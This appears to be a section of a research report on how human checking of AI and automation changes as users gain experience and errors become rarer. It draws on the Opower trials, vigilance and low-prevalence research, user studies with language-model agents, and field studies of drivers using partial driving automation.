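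In the first ten trials, with about 508,000 households, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott then used detailed data on those households to predict the savings at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as electric heating. Two standard methods overstated the later savings by 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points, an average of about 0.5. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, the later sites saved about 1.2% on average, so the forecast was roughly 40% too high. Each trial had a random control group and was sound for its own site, but the error came from generalising the results to other sites.

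Allcott sets out the assumptions behind such a forecast. Let D = 1 for a household in the early sites and D = 0 for one in the later sites. Y(1) is the electricity the household would use with the letters, Y(0) is what it would use without them, and X is everything the researcher has measured about it. The main assumption, external unconfoundedness, is

D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In words, among households with the same measured characteristics, those in early and late sites respond alike to the letters. The companion assumption, external overlap, is

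0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1

This requires that every kind of household in the later sites had some chance of being in the early ones. If none of the early homes had electric heating, the early trials would contain no evidence about how such homes respond.

Differences in how sites respond needn't bias early evidence if, across many sites, they average out between early and late ones. Here they didn't, even with ten sites spread around the country. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers saved more. For-profit utilities tended to wait until the early results were in and conservation rules became stricter, and their customers saved less, perhaps because those customers were less engaged. Within a single utility, managers often began with heavy electricity users, who had more to cut. Each later site at the same utility saved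 about 0.09 points less than the one before.

Some of the selection had the opposite effect. Large utilities were more likely to join, but the letters seemed to work less well there, possibly because city dwellers know their neighbours less. Even with rich data on individual households, Allcott couldn't have predicted from the first ten sites whether the later savings would be larger or smaller. Adding the utilities' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline. Of the 101 later sites, 61 fell outside the range of utility characteristics covered by the first ten.

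This could happen without anyone deliberately choosing sites that would make the program look good. At first, neither Opower nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. A firm that pilots an AI agent in whichever department volunteers could unintentionally introduce a similar bias.

Allcott also considered whether all households had become less responsive after 2009, which would have made the later sites do worse whoever lived there. He couldn't completely exclude this, but changes in local wages and electricity use didn't account for the decline. He also cites evidence that savings tended to grow the longer a programme ran. So more time in a programme probably increased savings while a later start reduced them, and a study that followed only the first households would have missed the effect of starting later.

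We can't infer the size or direction of any error in studies of AI oversight from the 0.5-point error. Allcott measured energy savings, and households received the letters without asking for them. People often choose AI products for themselves, which adds selection that the Opower trials barely had, so early adopters could be more or less careful than later ones.

A medical example in Allcott's paper shows how a trial's results can look too good because of who takes part. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. An AI pilot staffed by people who are good at reviewing work could mislead in the same way.

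Applying findings about AI use to later users also often requires a stronger assumption than the Opower forecast did. Allcott wanted to carry over an effect, the difference the letters made. A similar finding for AI would be that links to sources raise the share of errors users catch by 10 percentage points. A finding that users catch 56% of errors is a level, and it carries over only if early and late users with the same measured characteristics have the same catch rate (D ⊥ Y | X). Early and late users could benefit equally from the links but have very different catch rates without them.

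Reweighting early data by occupation cannot show how later users will perform, because they may differ from early users in the same occupation. If four in five early users are programmers who catch 60% of errors, and the rest are lawyers who catch 40%, the average is 56%. If those proportions later reverse, reweighting the early data gives 44%. But the lawyers in the early data chose to use the tool when few of their colleagues did. If the lawyers who arrive later catch only 30%, the true average will be 36%.

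### How ChatGPT's users have changed

ChatGPT's users have changed too much to treat early and late adopters as interchangeable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but the gender gap narrowed dramatically. Adoption also grew faster in lower-income countries.

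The changes continued in 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people with typically feminine names made up more than half of the users whose gender it could infer. People under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter, but over the year to mid-2026 the over-35s' share rose in almost every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. These age figures cover only users who told OpenAI their age.

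The purpose of a ChatGPT message may matter more for oversight than the user's age or gender. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, even as work messages also increased. At work, a manager or client may notice a mistake that the user missed, but someone asking about a recipe or a rash at home often has nobody else to check the answer. If people check personal answers less often than work answers, the average rate of checking would fall as personal use grew, even if nobody became less careful with either.

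Part of the apparent move away from work may come from which records are included. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes Codex and accounts managed by organisations, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. When an employee's firm buys her a company account, her work messages drop out of the data, but her personal ones may remain.

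Use of Claude's chat product changed in a similar way over a much shorter period. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to new sign-ups by more casual users, which is a start-date effect. It attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' holidays, a calendar effect that should reverse when term begins. With only three months of data, analysts can't tell a school break from a lasting change in users unless they know to check for the break.

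A researcher could reweight an early study of checking to match the ages and occupations of today's ChatGPT users, provided the study included enough people of each kind. Language can be harder to adjust for. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. If the early study tested only English speakers, it has no participants who could represent these users (a failure of external overlap), so the researcher would have to run a new study with them.

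## Work out how checking changes as errors become rarer

When an AI product improves, the people who check it see fewer mistakes. Psychologists have studied similar situations since the 1940s and have often found that people detect a smaller share of problems when problems are rarer. These findings come from four effects that have different causes and work over different periods.

| Effect | What brings it on | Time scale |
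|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Watching without a break for brief signals | Half an hour |
| Complacency | Relying on steady automation while busy with other tasks | About 20 minutes |
| Low-prevalence effect | Searching for something that is rarely there | As long as it stays rare |
| Habituation | Seeing the same warning again and again | Days to weeks |

### Long watches and steady automation

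During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss things. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, described his test in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

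Grier et al. (2003) attribute this decrement to the effort of watching, which drains people's capacity to pay attention and leaves them tired, irritable and prone to headaches. On a rival account, the task is so monotonous that people stop thinking about it. Either way, the effect applies to continuous watching for signals that soon vanish. A developer who follows an agent's commands as they scroll past is watching in this way, but someone reading a finished report isn't, because the text stays on the page.

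Research on complacency began with pilots. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults steer and manage the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while software watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The researchers warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed within ten seconds. Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 per block for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels.

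People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with steady software kept catching few. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports that this gap opened after about 20 minutes. The gap also depended on people having other tasks. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

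The 1992 experiment did not show that people check less well when errors are rarer. People whose software always caught nine malfunctions per block, leaving seven for them to find, did no better than people whose software always caught 14, leaving two. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. But if the result carries over to AI, users may be more alert with an erratic new product than with a mature one that makes equally many mistakes at a steady rate.

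### Rare targets and repeated warnings

Rarity itself makes things easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this task differs from Mackworth's because the image remains visible until the searcher chooses to move on.

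People are more likely to miss what they are checking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

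Part of the explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets typically give up sooner and produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. A reviewer of AI output who changed like this would miss more errors but also waste less time on correct work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people labeling data also missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

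Adding reviewers usually reduces missed errors. In the labelling experiments, pooling several people's judgements lowered the miss rate in almost every condition, but it failed in one where only 10% of the items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. The arithmetic of majority voting explains why. If three people work independently and each misses 30% of errors, the majority misses 22%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses 65%. An organisation could cut that 65% to 22% by letting any single objection stop an output, but it would have to deal with more false alarms.

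Fleck and Mitroff (2007) are more hopeful. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they found that many misses in such experiments are hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. An undo button might therefore let reviewers reverse some mistaken approvals of AI work. But it wouldn't help reviewers who never saw the error, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research has found the effect hard to reduce.

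Habituation can weaken people's response to warnings even when danger is common. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, asked people to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. They told participants to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The 102 people in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day, more than a third of which listed a dangerous permission.

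At the start, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Some participants in both groups may have relaxed because the risky apps seemed to do no harm, but that doesn't explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, a break of at least a day also raised the odds of rejecting the next risky app, by about as much as seeing 29 more fixed-design warnings lowered them. In a separate five-day experiment, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings fell across the week but partly recovered overnight.

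### From minutes to years

None of these experiments shows that checking declines over years. The detection rate of Mackworth's participants fell by about ten percentage points between the first half-hour and the second, but it had almost levelled off by the second hour. The flight-simulation sessions totalled two hours per person. Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks, which is still a short time in the life of a product, and the overnight recovery suggests that daily losses don't simply accumulate.

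The low-prevalence effect seems the most likely to matter in mature use, because it depends on how often targets appear and practising radiologists still show it. But the mammography result compares two settings, so it doesn't show that the radiologists had become worse during their careers. If AI errors are rare, newcomers may also catch only a small share of them, and that share may stay low rather than decline over time.

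### When checking less is right

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to prepare invoices. Checking an invoice takes her two minutes, and she finds 80% of the errors when she checks. An error that gets through takes her an hour of phone calls and corrections to fix. If one invoice in ten is wrong, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If one in a hundred is wrong, the same check saves about half a minute, so she is better off skipping it.

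The general rule is that checking pays when

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that an output is wrong, c is the catch rate, L is the loss that catching an error prevents, and k is the cost of checking. The bookkeeper breaks even when about 4% of the invoices are wrong. For invoices on which an error would cost her ten hours, she should keep checking even at an error rate of 1%, because each check saves 4.8 minutes on average. A sensible response to an improving system is therefore to concentrate on the outputs where mistakes would be expensive.

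Many users say they do something like this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, and 51% said they did so selectively. A quarter said their checking depended on the consequences of a wrong answer. One participant also reported checking more when an answer seemed illogical or was outside their existing knowledge. These are self-reports, so they may reflect what people intend to do more accurately than what they usually do.

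The effort of checking can also lead people to stop using AI for some tasks. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped asking language models for research papers because sorting through the invented ones took at least as long as finding real ones. Altogether, 22 participants gave up AI for particular tasks but kept it for the rest. If users stop using AI for the tasks that need the most checking, they will appear to check less carefully on average, even if they check the remaining tasks as carefully as before.

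The low-prevalence effect complicates the rule because the catch rate, c, can fall along with the error rate, p. If p drops from 10% to 1% and c from 80% to 20%, the expected benefit of a check falls by a factor of 40. A two-minute check would then be worthwhile only if catching an error saved more than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. For many outputs, improving the check, for example with an automatic test, would make more sense than asking people to keep reading everything.

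The rule also assumes that the user knows the error rate, but she sees only the errors she catches. If the bookkeeper's error rate were exactly at the break-even point, each check would have a one in thirty chance of revealing a mistake. She would need about 90 checks in a row without a mistake to be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. People who relax after ten good answers have much weaker evidence. An update can also raise the error rate again, so occasional checks are useful even when the chance of catching an error doesn't justify them on its own.

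People may also check too little because someone else bears the loss. If the bookkeeper loses only five minutes to a mistake and her client makes the phone calls, she has little reason to check, even when one invoice in ten is wrong and the client would be better off if she did.

### The dispute over complacency

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that we can't infer complacency from missed signals alone. Even an ideal operator can't watch several instruments continuously, and so will miss some brief failures. The test for complacency is whether the operator looks less often than the best possible strategy would require. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, quotes their objection that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

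Their argument applies to the flight simulation. Participants had to steer and manage fuel while watching for failures that lasted ten seconds, and the researchers told them to concentrate on the manual tasks. They might have had to miss some failures to steer well. But the people with alternating software were much better at catching failures and, according to the 1992 report, reacted no more slowly. Steady automation therefore made people worse at catching failures than they could have been, whether or not "complacency" is the right word.

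*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later calculated an optimal strategy for a flight simulation of this kind and applied it to published data. In the model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with steady, highly reliable automation fell further short of that pattern than others did, which seems to support the claim that they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may have performed poorly partly because they had not yet learned how to divide their attention.

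The same dispute arises whenever a log shows AI users checking less. Before calling them complacent, a researcher would need to know how often they check, and to estimate how often errors occur, how much is lost when one is missed and how much effort checking takes.

### How many errors slip through

Fewer errors can get through even when people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts 1,000 letters a month, of which 100 are wrong. Staff catch 80% of the errors, so 20 wrong letters reach customers. A later version makes only 10 errors per 1,000 letters. Staff now catch just 20% of them, so 8 wrong letters reach customers, fewer than half as many as before.

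If the insurer then sends ten times as many letters, 80 wrong ones go out each month, four times as many as at the start. Each letter is still less likely to be wrong than before (0.8% compared with 2%). A customer deciding whether to trust a letter should care about that percentage, but a regulator handling the complaints may care more about the total number of wrong letters.

We can write the expected loss as

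N × p × (1 − c) × L

where N is the number of outputs and L is now the average loss from an error that slips through. In the example, p falls to a tenth of its former value, while the share of errors that staff miss (1 − c) rises fourfold, from 20% to 80%. Together these changes multiply the loss by 0.4. The total loss therefore grows only if the growth in use, multiplied by the growth in the average loss per error, exceeds 2.5.

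More severe errors can reverse the conclusion even if use doesn't grow. Suppose the 20 early errors cost $50 each, or $1,000 in total. As the system improves, the insurer also lets it draft settlement offers. Seven of the eight later errors cost $50 each, but the other is a mistaken offer that costs $5,000. The total is now $5,350, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors as before.

The effect also depends on how well staff checked originally. Suppose a system that made 100 errors now makes 10, and staff stop checking altogether, so all 10 get through. If staff used to catch 80% of errors, 20 got through before, so the results are still better. If they used to catch 95%, only 5 got through before, so the results are worse. A better AI system can therefore most easily lead to worse results in work that people check very well.

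The catch rate in the example could fall even if staff stayed just as careful. Suppose they caught all 80 obvious errors among the original 100 and none of the 20 subtle ones. If the new version makes 2 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones, equally attentive staff will catch 2 out of 10, so the catch rate still falls from 80% to 20%. The mammography study avoided this problem by using the same cancers in both settings. A researcher could do the same by planting identical errors among the outputs of the old and new versions.

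### Within a session with a language model

Recent experiments have begun to track how people check the output of language models as they use them. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned and carried out tasks with a system of several language-model agents. Early in the session, they often recalculated figures or inspected intermediate results. In the second half, as they grew tired and hurried to finish, they tended to accept outputs that looked plausible.

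Participants' trust in the system averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale during the task, compared with 3.6 for language models in general beforehand. Because the ratings cover different things, the increase may partly mean that people liked this system better than others. The hurry to finish is also specific to the end of a session, so it could return every day without getting worse from month to month.

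The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* became better at finding errors. Each worked with a coding agent on two rounds of three tasks, and one task in each round contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. This feedback may have outweighed any fatigue, though participants had also had more practice with the interface by the second round.

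The benefit of seeing the agent fail may be short-lived. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. One regular AI user interviewed for the same paper said success had a similar effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

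Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at resolving the hidden defects. This is weak evidence that, as AI use matures, experience with agents alone will neither teach people to oversee them nor make people careless. Programming skill seemed to matter more, with beginners resolving 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

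The experiment also shows how far laboratory error rates can be from those of a mature product. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Suppose careful checking takes those five extra minutes (some of which must have been spent on repairs) and finds half of the defects. When one task in three has a hidden defect, as in the experiment, careful checking saves time on average if a missed defect wastes more than 30 minutes. When one task in a hundred has one, a missed defect would have to waste more than about 17 hours. A participant who checks everything in the laboratory might therefore reasonably check much less at work.

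*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026) recorded where people looked while they followed sometimes faulty guidance. Eighteen participants wore augmented-reality headsets and used a machine to mix coloured water. A language-model assistant gave them instructions, and a correct manual was visible beside the chat. The assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps in the first task and made no mistakes in the next two tasks. Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, including four who followed all three.

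From the first task to the third, the average time spent looking at the manual fell by more than half, but so did the time spent looking at the chat, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people checked less. The manual's share of the time spent on the two displays fell from 48% to 44% among people who had followed a wrong instruction and rose from 50% to 53% among those who hadn't. Participants may have needed less help as they got to know the machine. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, Rejc couldn't separate this learning from a change in how carefully they checked. Time spent on the manual didn't predict how many wrong instructions a person followed in the first task.

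Participants' trust in the assistant fell after the faulty task and didn't recover during the two correct ones. Rejc asked people how much they trusted the system, and a person can keep distrusting an assistant without checking its work. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the programming experiment, where detection dropped sharply after one correct task. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation that includes an experiment with four sessions over two weeks, also found that trust and reliance develop differently over time. Early experiences sometimes led people to rely on AI too much or too little for a while, and growing familiarity made them more tolerant of its errors.

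## Compare drivers new to automation with those used to it

Cars with partial driving automation provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise a fairly reliable machine once they are used to it. Adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, while a second feature keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system reaches its limits.

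Cameras inside the car record where drivers look and what they do with their hands, so researchers don't have to rely on drivers' own accounts. The same people also drive the same car with the automation off, which gives a baseline that studies of AI users often lack.

The technology has spread quickly. Only about 4% of registered American vehicles had it in 2022, according to an estimate cited in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) describes it as ubiquitous on new vehicles in the United States. The main studies used cars from the 2010s, so even their experienced drivers were early adopters.

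### Owners and borrowers

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) compared two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C. Thirty people drove their own cars for about a year each. Another 120, most with little or no experience of driving automation, each borrowed a car for four weeks. Analysts watched short clips of ordinary driving and noted whether the driver was also doing something else, such as texting, eating or talking to a passenger.

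Owners were doing a second task in 58% of clips with the automation on and in 47% with it available but off. The researchers compare these rates using odds, the share of clips with a second task divided by the share without one. The odds were 1.38 (58/42) with automation on and 0.89 (47/53) with it off, an increase of about 55%. For tasks that occupied the eyes or hands, the odds in the researchers' model were 81% higher with automation on (95% confidence interval 20% to 174%).

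Borrowers showed no such increase. They were doing something besides driving in 60% of clips with the automation on and in 69% with both features off. The difference was clearest for conversation and other mainly mental tasks, and was not significant for tasks that occupied the eyes or hands.

To explain the contrast, Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers go through three phases. In the novelty phase, they test the automation in real traffic and may not fully trust it. In the second phase, they have a working idea of what it can do and may start to rely on it too much. In the third, experienced users know the system well and use it often, so they may become drowsy or inattentive, especially if nothing has gone wrong. The researchers assume the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks, which would mean the borrowers never left it.

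If mistrust explained the borrowers' behaviour, we would expect them to be unusually attentive with the automation on. But they did other things in 60% of those clips, about as often as owners did (58%). The groups differed more when driving manually, at 69% for borrowers and 47% for owners. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the borrowers' clips lasted 15 seconds and the owners' ten, which gave borrowers more time to start a second task. Measures of where drivers looked fit the hypothesis slightly better. With automation on, owners had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, compared with 17% for borrowers. Without it, the figures were 13% for owners and 18% for borrowers.

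The researchers also checked for a novelty phase among the owners, five of whom had had their cars for less than three months. Without these five, the odds of a visual or manual task were twice as high with automation on as with it off, up from 1.8 times with all owners included. The change is small given the wide confidence interval.

The groups also differed in several ways besides experience, any of which could have contributed to the contrast. The owners had chosen cars with these features, and 12 of the 30 drove Teslas. Some of the other owners' cars only nudged the driver back when the car drifted out of its lane, rather than steering continuously. The borrowers drove five models selected by the researchers, who gave them about an hour and a half of instruction but gave the owners none. Analysts also matched each owner's clips by time of day, type of day and speed, but not the borrowers'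 clips.

An early study of the borrowers' crashes and near-crashes would have made the automation look more dangerous. They had 0.20 of these events per 1,000 minutes with automation on and 0.10 with it off. Owners had 0.23 and 0.20, which wasn't a significant difference. Borrowers may have got into trouble while testing what the car could do, though their data included only 54 events. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), second tasks had no significant effect on the rate of these events in either group. The owners' greater distraction therefore doesn't by itself show that they were less safe.

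### The same borrowers, hour by hour

Following the same people as they gain experience is a better test of the novelty phase. In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, Klauer, Han and colleagues reanalyzed data from the 82 borrowers who had used the automation for more than three hours in total. They divided each person's use into the first three hours, the next five and everything after that.

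High-risk tasks, such as texting, became more common over the three phases when the automation was on and less common when it was available but off. All 82 people borrowed a car and received the same kind of training, so differences in how they got the car or were trained can't explain the pattern. The pattern also suggests that behaviour can change within hours of use, well before the end of the four-week loan.

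But the borrowers may not have been texting more overall. Klauer and Fincannon, in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, report that the combination of phase and automation had a significant effect, but neither did on its own. Drivers could have produced this result by learning to switch the automation on before picking up the phone. For example, someone who sends ten texts a week might at first send five with automation on and five with it off, and later eight and two. They would be texting more under automation, but their total would be the same.

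Dunn and colleagues already raised this possibility about the owners. They point out that if drivers are going to do something else anyway, the best time is when the car is helping to steer and brake. The shift could even be an improvement if the automation makes up for the driver's lost attention. Klauer and Fincannon acknowledge that their analysis doesn't measure risk. They classified tasks as risky based on studies of ordinary cars, and the same tasks may be more or less dangerous with automation on.

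The last phase also has a selection problem, because only people who used the automation a lot could reach it. For speed, Klauer and Fincannon reduced this problem by analysing drivers with less and more use separately. Drivers chose higher speeds when switching on the automation after their first three hours, but those who continued past eight hours showed no further increase. On this measure, at least, extending the initial trend would have predicted too much speeding.

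### One car model, three groups

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. Drivers are supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel while using it. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

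The 2024 study by Reagan and colleagues added two more groups, who drove the same cars after software updates. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on visual or manual distractions, including phones, the car's controls, food and grooming. Group A is the original ten drivers, with an updated analysis.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | After first update | After both updates |
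| Emphasis of training | Where the system works and its limits | Where the system works and its limits | Benefits of using it |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, first then second fortnight | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist | 6%, then 19% | 7%, then 25% | 32%, then 34% |
| Time distracted when driving manually | 12%, then 17% | 13%, then 10% | 15%, then 19% |

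Groups A and B seem to have left a novelty phase. Both were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the next two. Group C was highly distracted from the start and changed little. A study that lasted only two weeks would have missed the later distraction in Groups A and B, though it would have detected the problem in Group C.

But the increases in groups A and B come from very little driving. The table covers only motorway-type roads, speeds above 25 miles per hour and video clear enough to analyse. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes or so under those conditions. They were distracted for about a quarter of that time, or nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming, so a single meal could account for much of the increase. Their use of phones and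 the car's controls fell. Group A's overall rise in distraction wasn't statistically significant, though its increases in eating and similar tasks and in driving with both hands off the wheel were.

The first software update kept the automated steering active in places where it had previously cut out, such as curves and tunnels. That could have encouraged drivers to look away, but group B also had this update and began with little distraction. The second update added more urgent warnings for drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Those warnings are unlikely to have made group C more distracted, though they may have helped keep its hands-off episodes short, at about four seconds on average.

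Training is a more plausible explanation. Researchers told group C about the system's benefits and demonstrated it before the drivers tried it, whereas the scripts for the other groups emphasised its limits. Drivers who have just heard how the system can help may trust it sooner. The researchers had also changed the recruitment rules, from a minimum daily commute to a minimum weekly mileage. Group C's drivers spent 9% of their total driving time holding a phone, compared with 2% in group A and 1% in group B, but in a group of nine, a few habitual phone users could account for much of that difference.

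Group C may also have gained experience faster. In the analysed driving, its drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in the first two weeks, compared with about 16 minutes in group A and 18 minutes in group B over the whole month. If adaptation depends on hours of use, group C could have left the novelty phase within days, and the two-week averages would hide the change.

Groups A and B don't quite fit this explanation, because they seem to have changed after a few minutes of use each, far less than the three hours in the first phase of the earlier reanalysis. They may have got used to the car as much as to its automation, or their figures may be too noisy to show a trend.

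We can't tell these explanations apart, because the software, training and recruitment rules all changed between groups B and C. This is the age-period-cohort problem again, with different training for the last cohort. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that his team couldn't say for sure whether the software had caused the differences. Randomly assigning drivers with the same software to the two kinds of training would at least isolate the effect of training.

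### A day each week without automation

In groups A and C, distraction also increased when people drove manually. Group A's distraction rose about 5 percentage points without automation and 13 with it, so perhaps a third of the increase was unrelated to Pilot Assist. Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah (2023) designed a study that could examine this more directly.

Researchers lent cars to 30 people who had never used partial automation and filmed their commutes for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, participants had to drive without automation. Analysts compared those commutes with ones from an ordinary day in similar weather. When analysts first watched the footage, they covered the automation display with painter's tape so that it wouldn't influence how they classified the driver's behaviour.

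The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) found that drivers did more tasks besides driving as the weeks went by, including more with their phones, but found no sign that the overall increase depended on whether the automation was on. It suggests that drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in those cars. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and may have changed little afterwards. Drivers may have been more careful than usual while the cameras were new, in which case a one-week study would have overestimated their usual care even without any automation.

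The results also depended on the comparison. Drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But compared with the control days, when they weren't allowed to use the automation, the only clear increase was in listening to the radio.

Drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when sensible people also avoid using their phones. Suppose a driver texts 10% of the time on clear roads and 2% in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on. If she uses it on clear roads and turns it off in heavy traffic, her texting rate will be 10% with it on and 2% with it off, even though the automation has had no effect. Studies that compare driving with automation on and off can therefore exaggerate how much it distracts people if drivers choose when to use it, as they did in the studies of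 owners and borrowers.

Even the control day isn't a perfect comparison, because it includes difficult stretches on which the driver might have switched the automation off. That should make drivers look more distracted with automation than on the control day. The researchers still found little difference, which strengthens their case that automation had little effect on distraction.

The study found no difference, but with only 30 participants it could have missed one. Analysts had footage from all 30 in the second week but from only 12 in the eighth, partly because the loans differed in length. Most of the cars had stronger steering assistance than some of the owners' cars in the 2019 comparison, so the two studies' results could reasonably differ.

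Other Utah results suggest that drivers did supervise the automation less closely over time. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed, usually because the driver wasn't holding the wheel firmly enough. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and silenced them with a little pressure on the wheel. In surveys, participants became more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely. In separate driving tests before and after the loan, their mental workload with automation fell, at least on the easier of two roads. This might mean they were paying less attention to the road, as the researchers suggest, or that they had become better at the same task.

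The Utah results and the hour-by-hour analysis of the borrowers can both be right. Drivers may do more second tasks in any car once it becomes familiar, and may also learn to save the riskiest ones for when the automation is on. The evidence for the first change is stronger because it includes days when researchers rather than drivers decided whether to use the automation.

### Newer studies of experienced drivers

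The most recent comparison, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of driver. It used one dataset of people with no experience of partial automation, two of people with experience of it, and one of drivers whose cars had no driving automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of driving time, when the automation was on than when it was available but off.

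This makes it less likely that the increase among the 30 owners was a quirk of one small sample. But the drivers again decided when to use the automation, so some of the difference could come from the roads and moments they chose. With more datasets of this kind, researchers could measure the difference more precisely, but they would still have that problem.

Inexperienced drivers also took longer than experienced ones to complete tasks on the central controls or instrument panel. A study of newcomers would therefore overstate how long each task distracts experienced drivers. If the newcomers were in borrowed cars, as in the earlier studies, they may have been slow because they were still learning where the buttons were. Experienced drivers could still be distracted for more time in total if they do these tasks more often.

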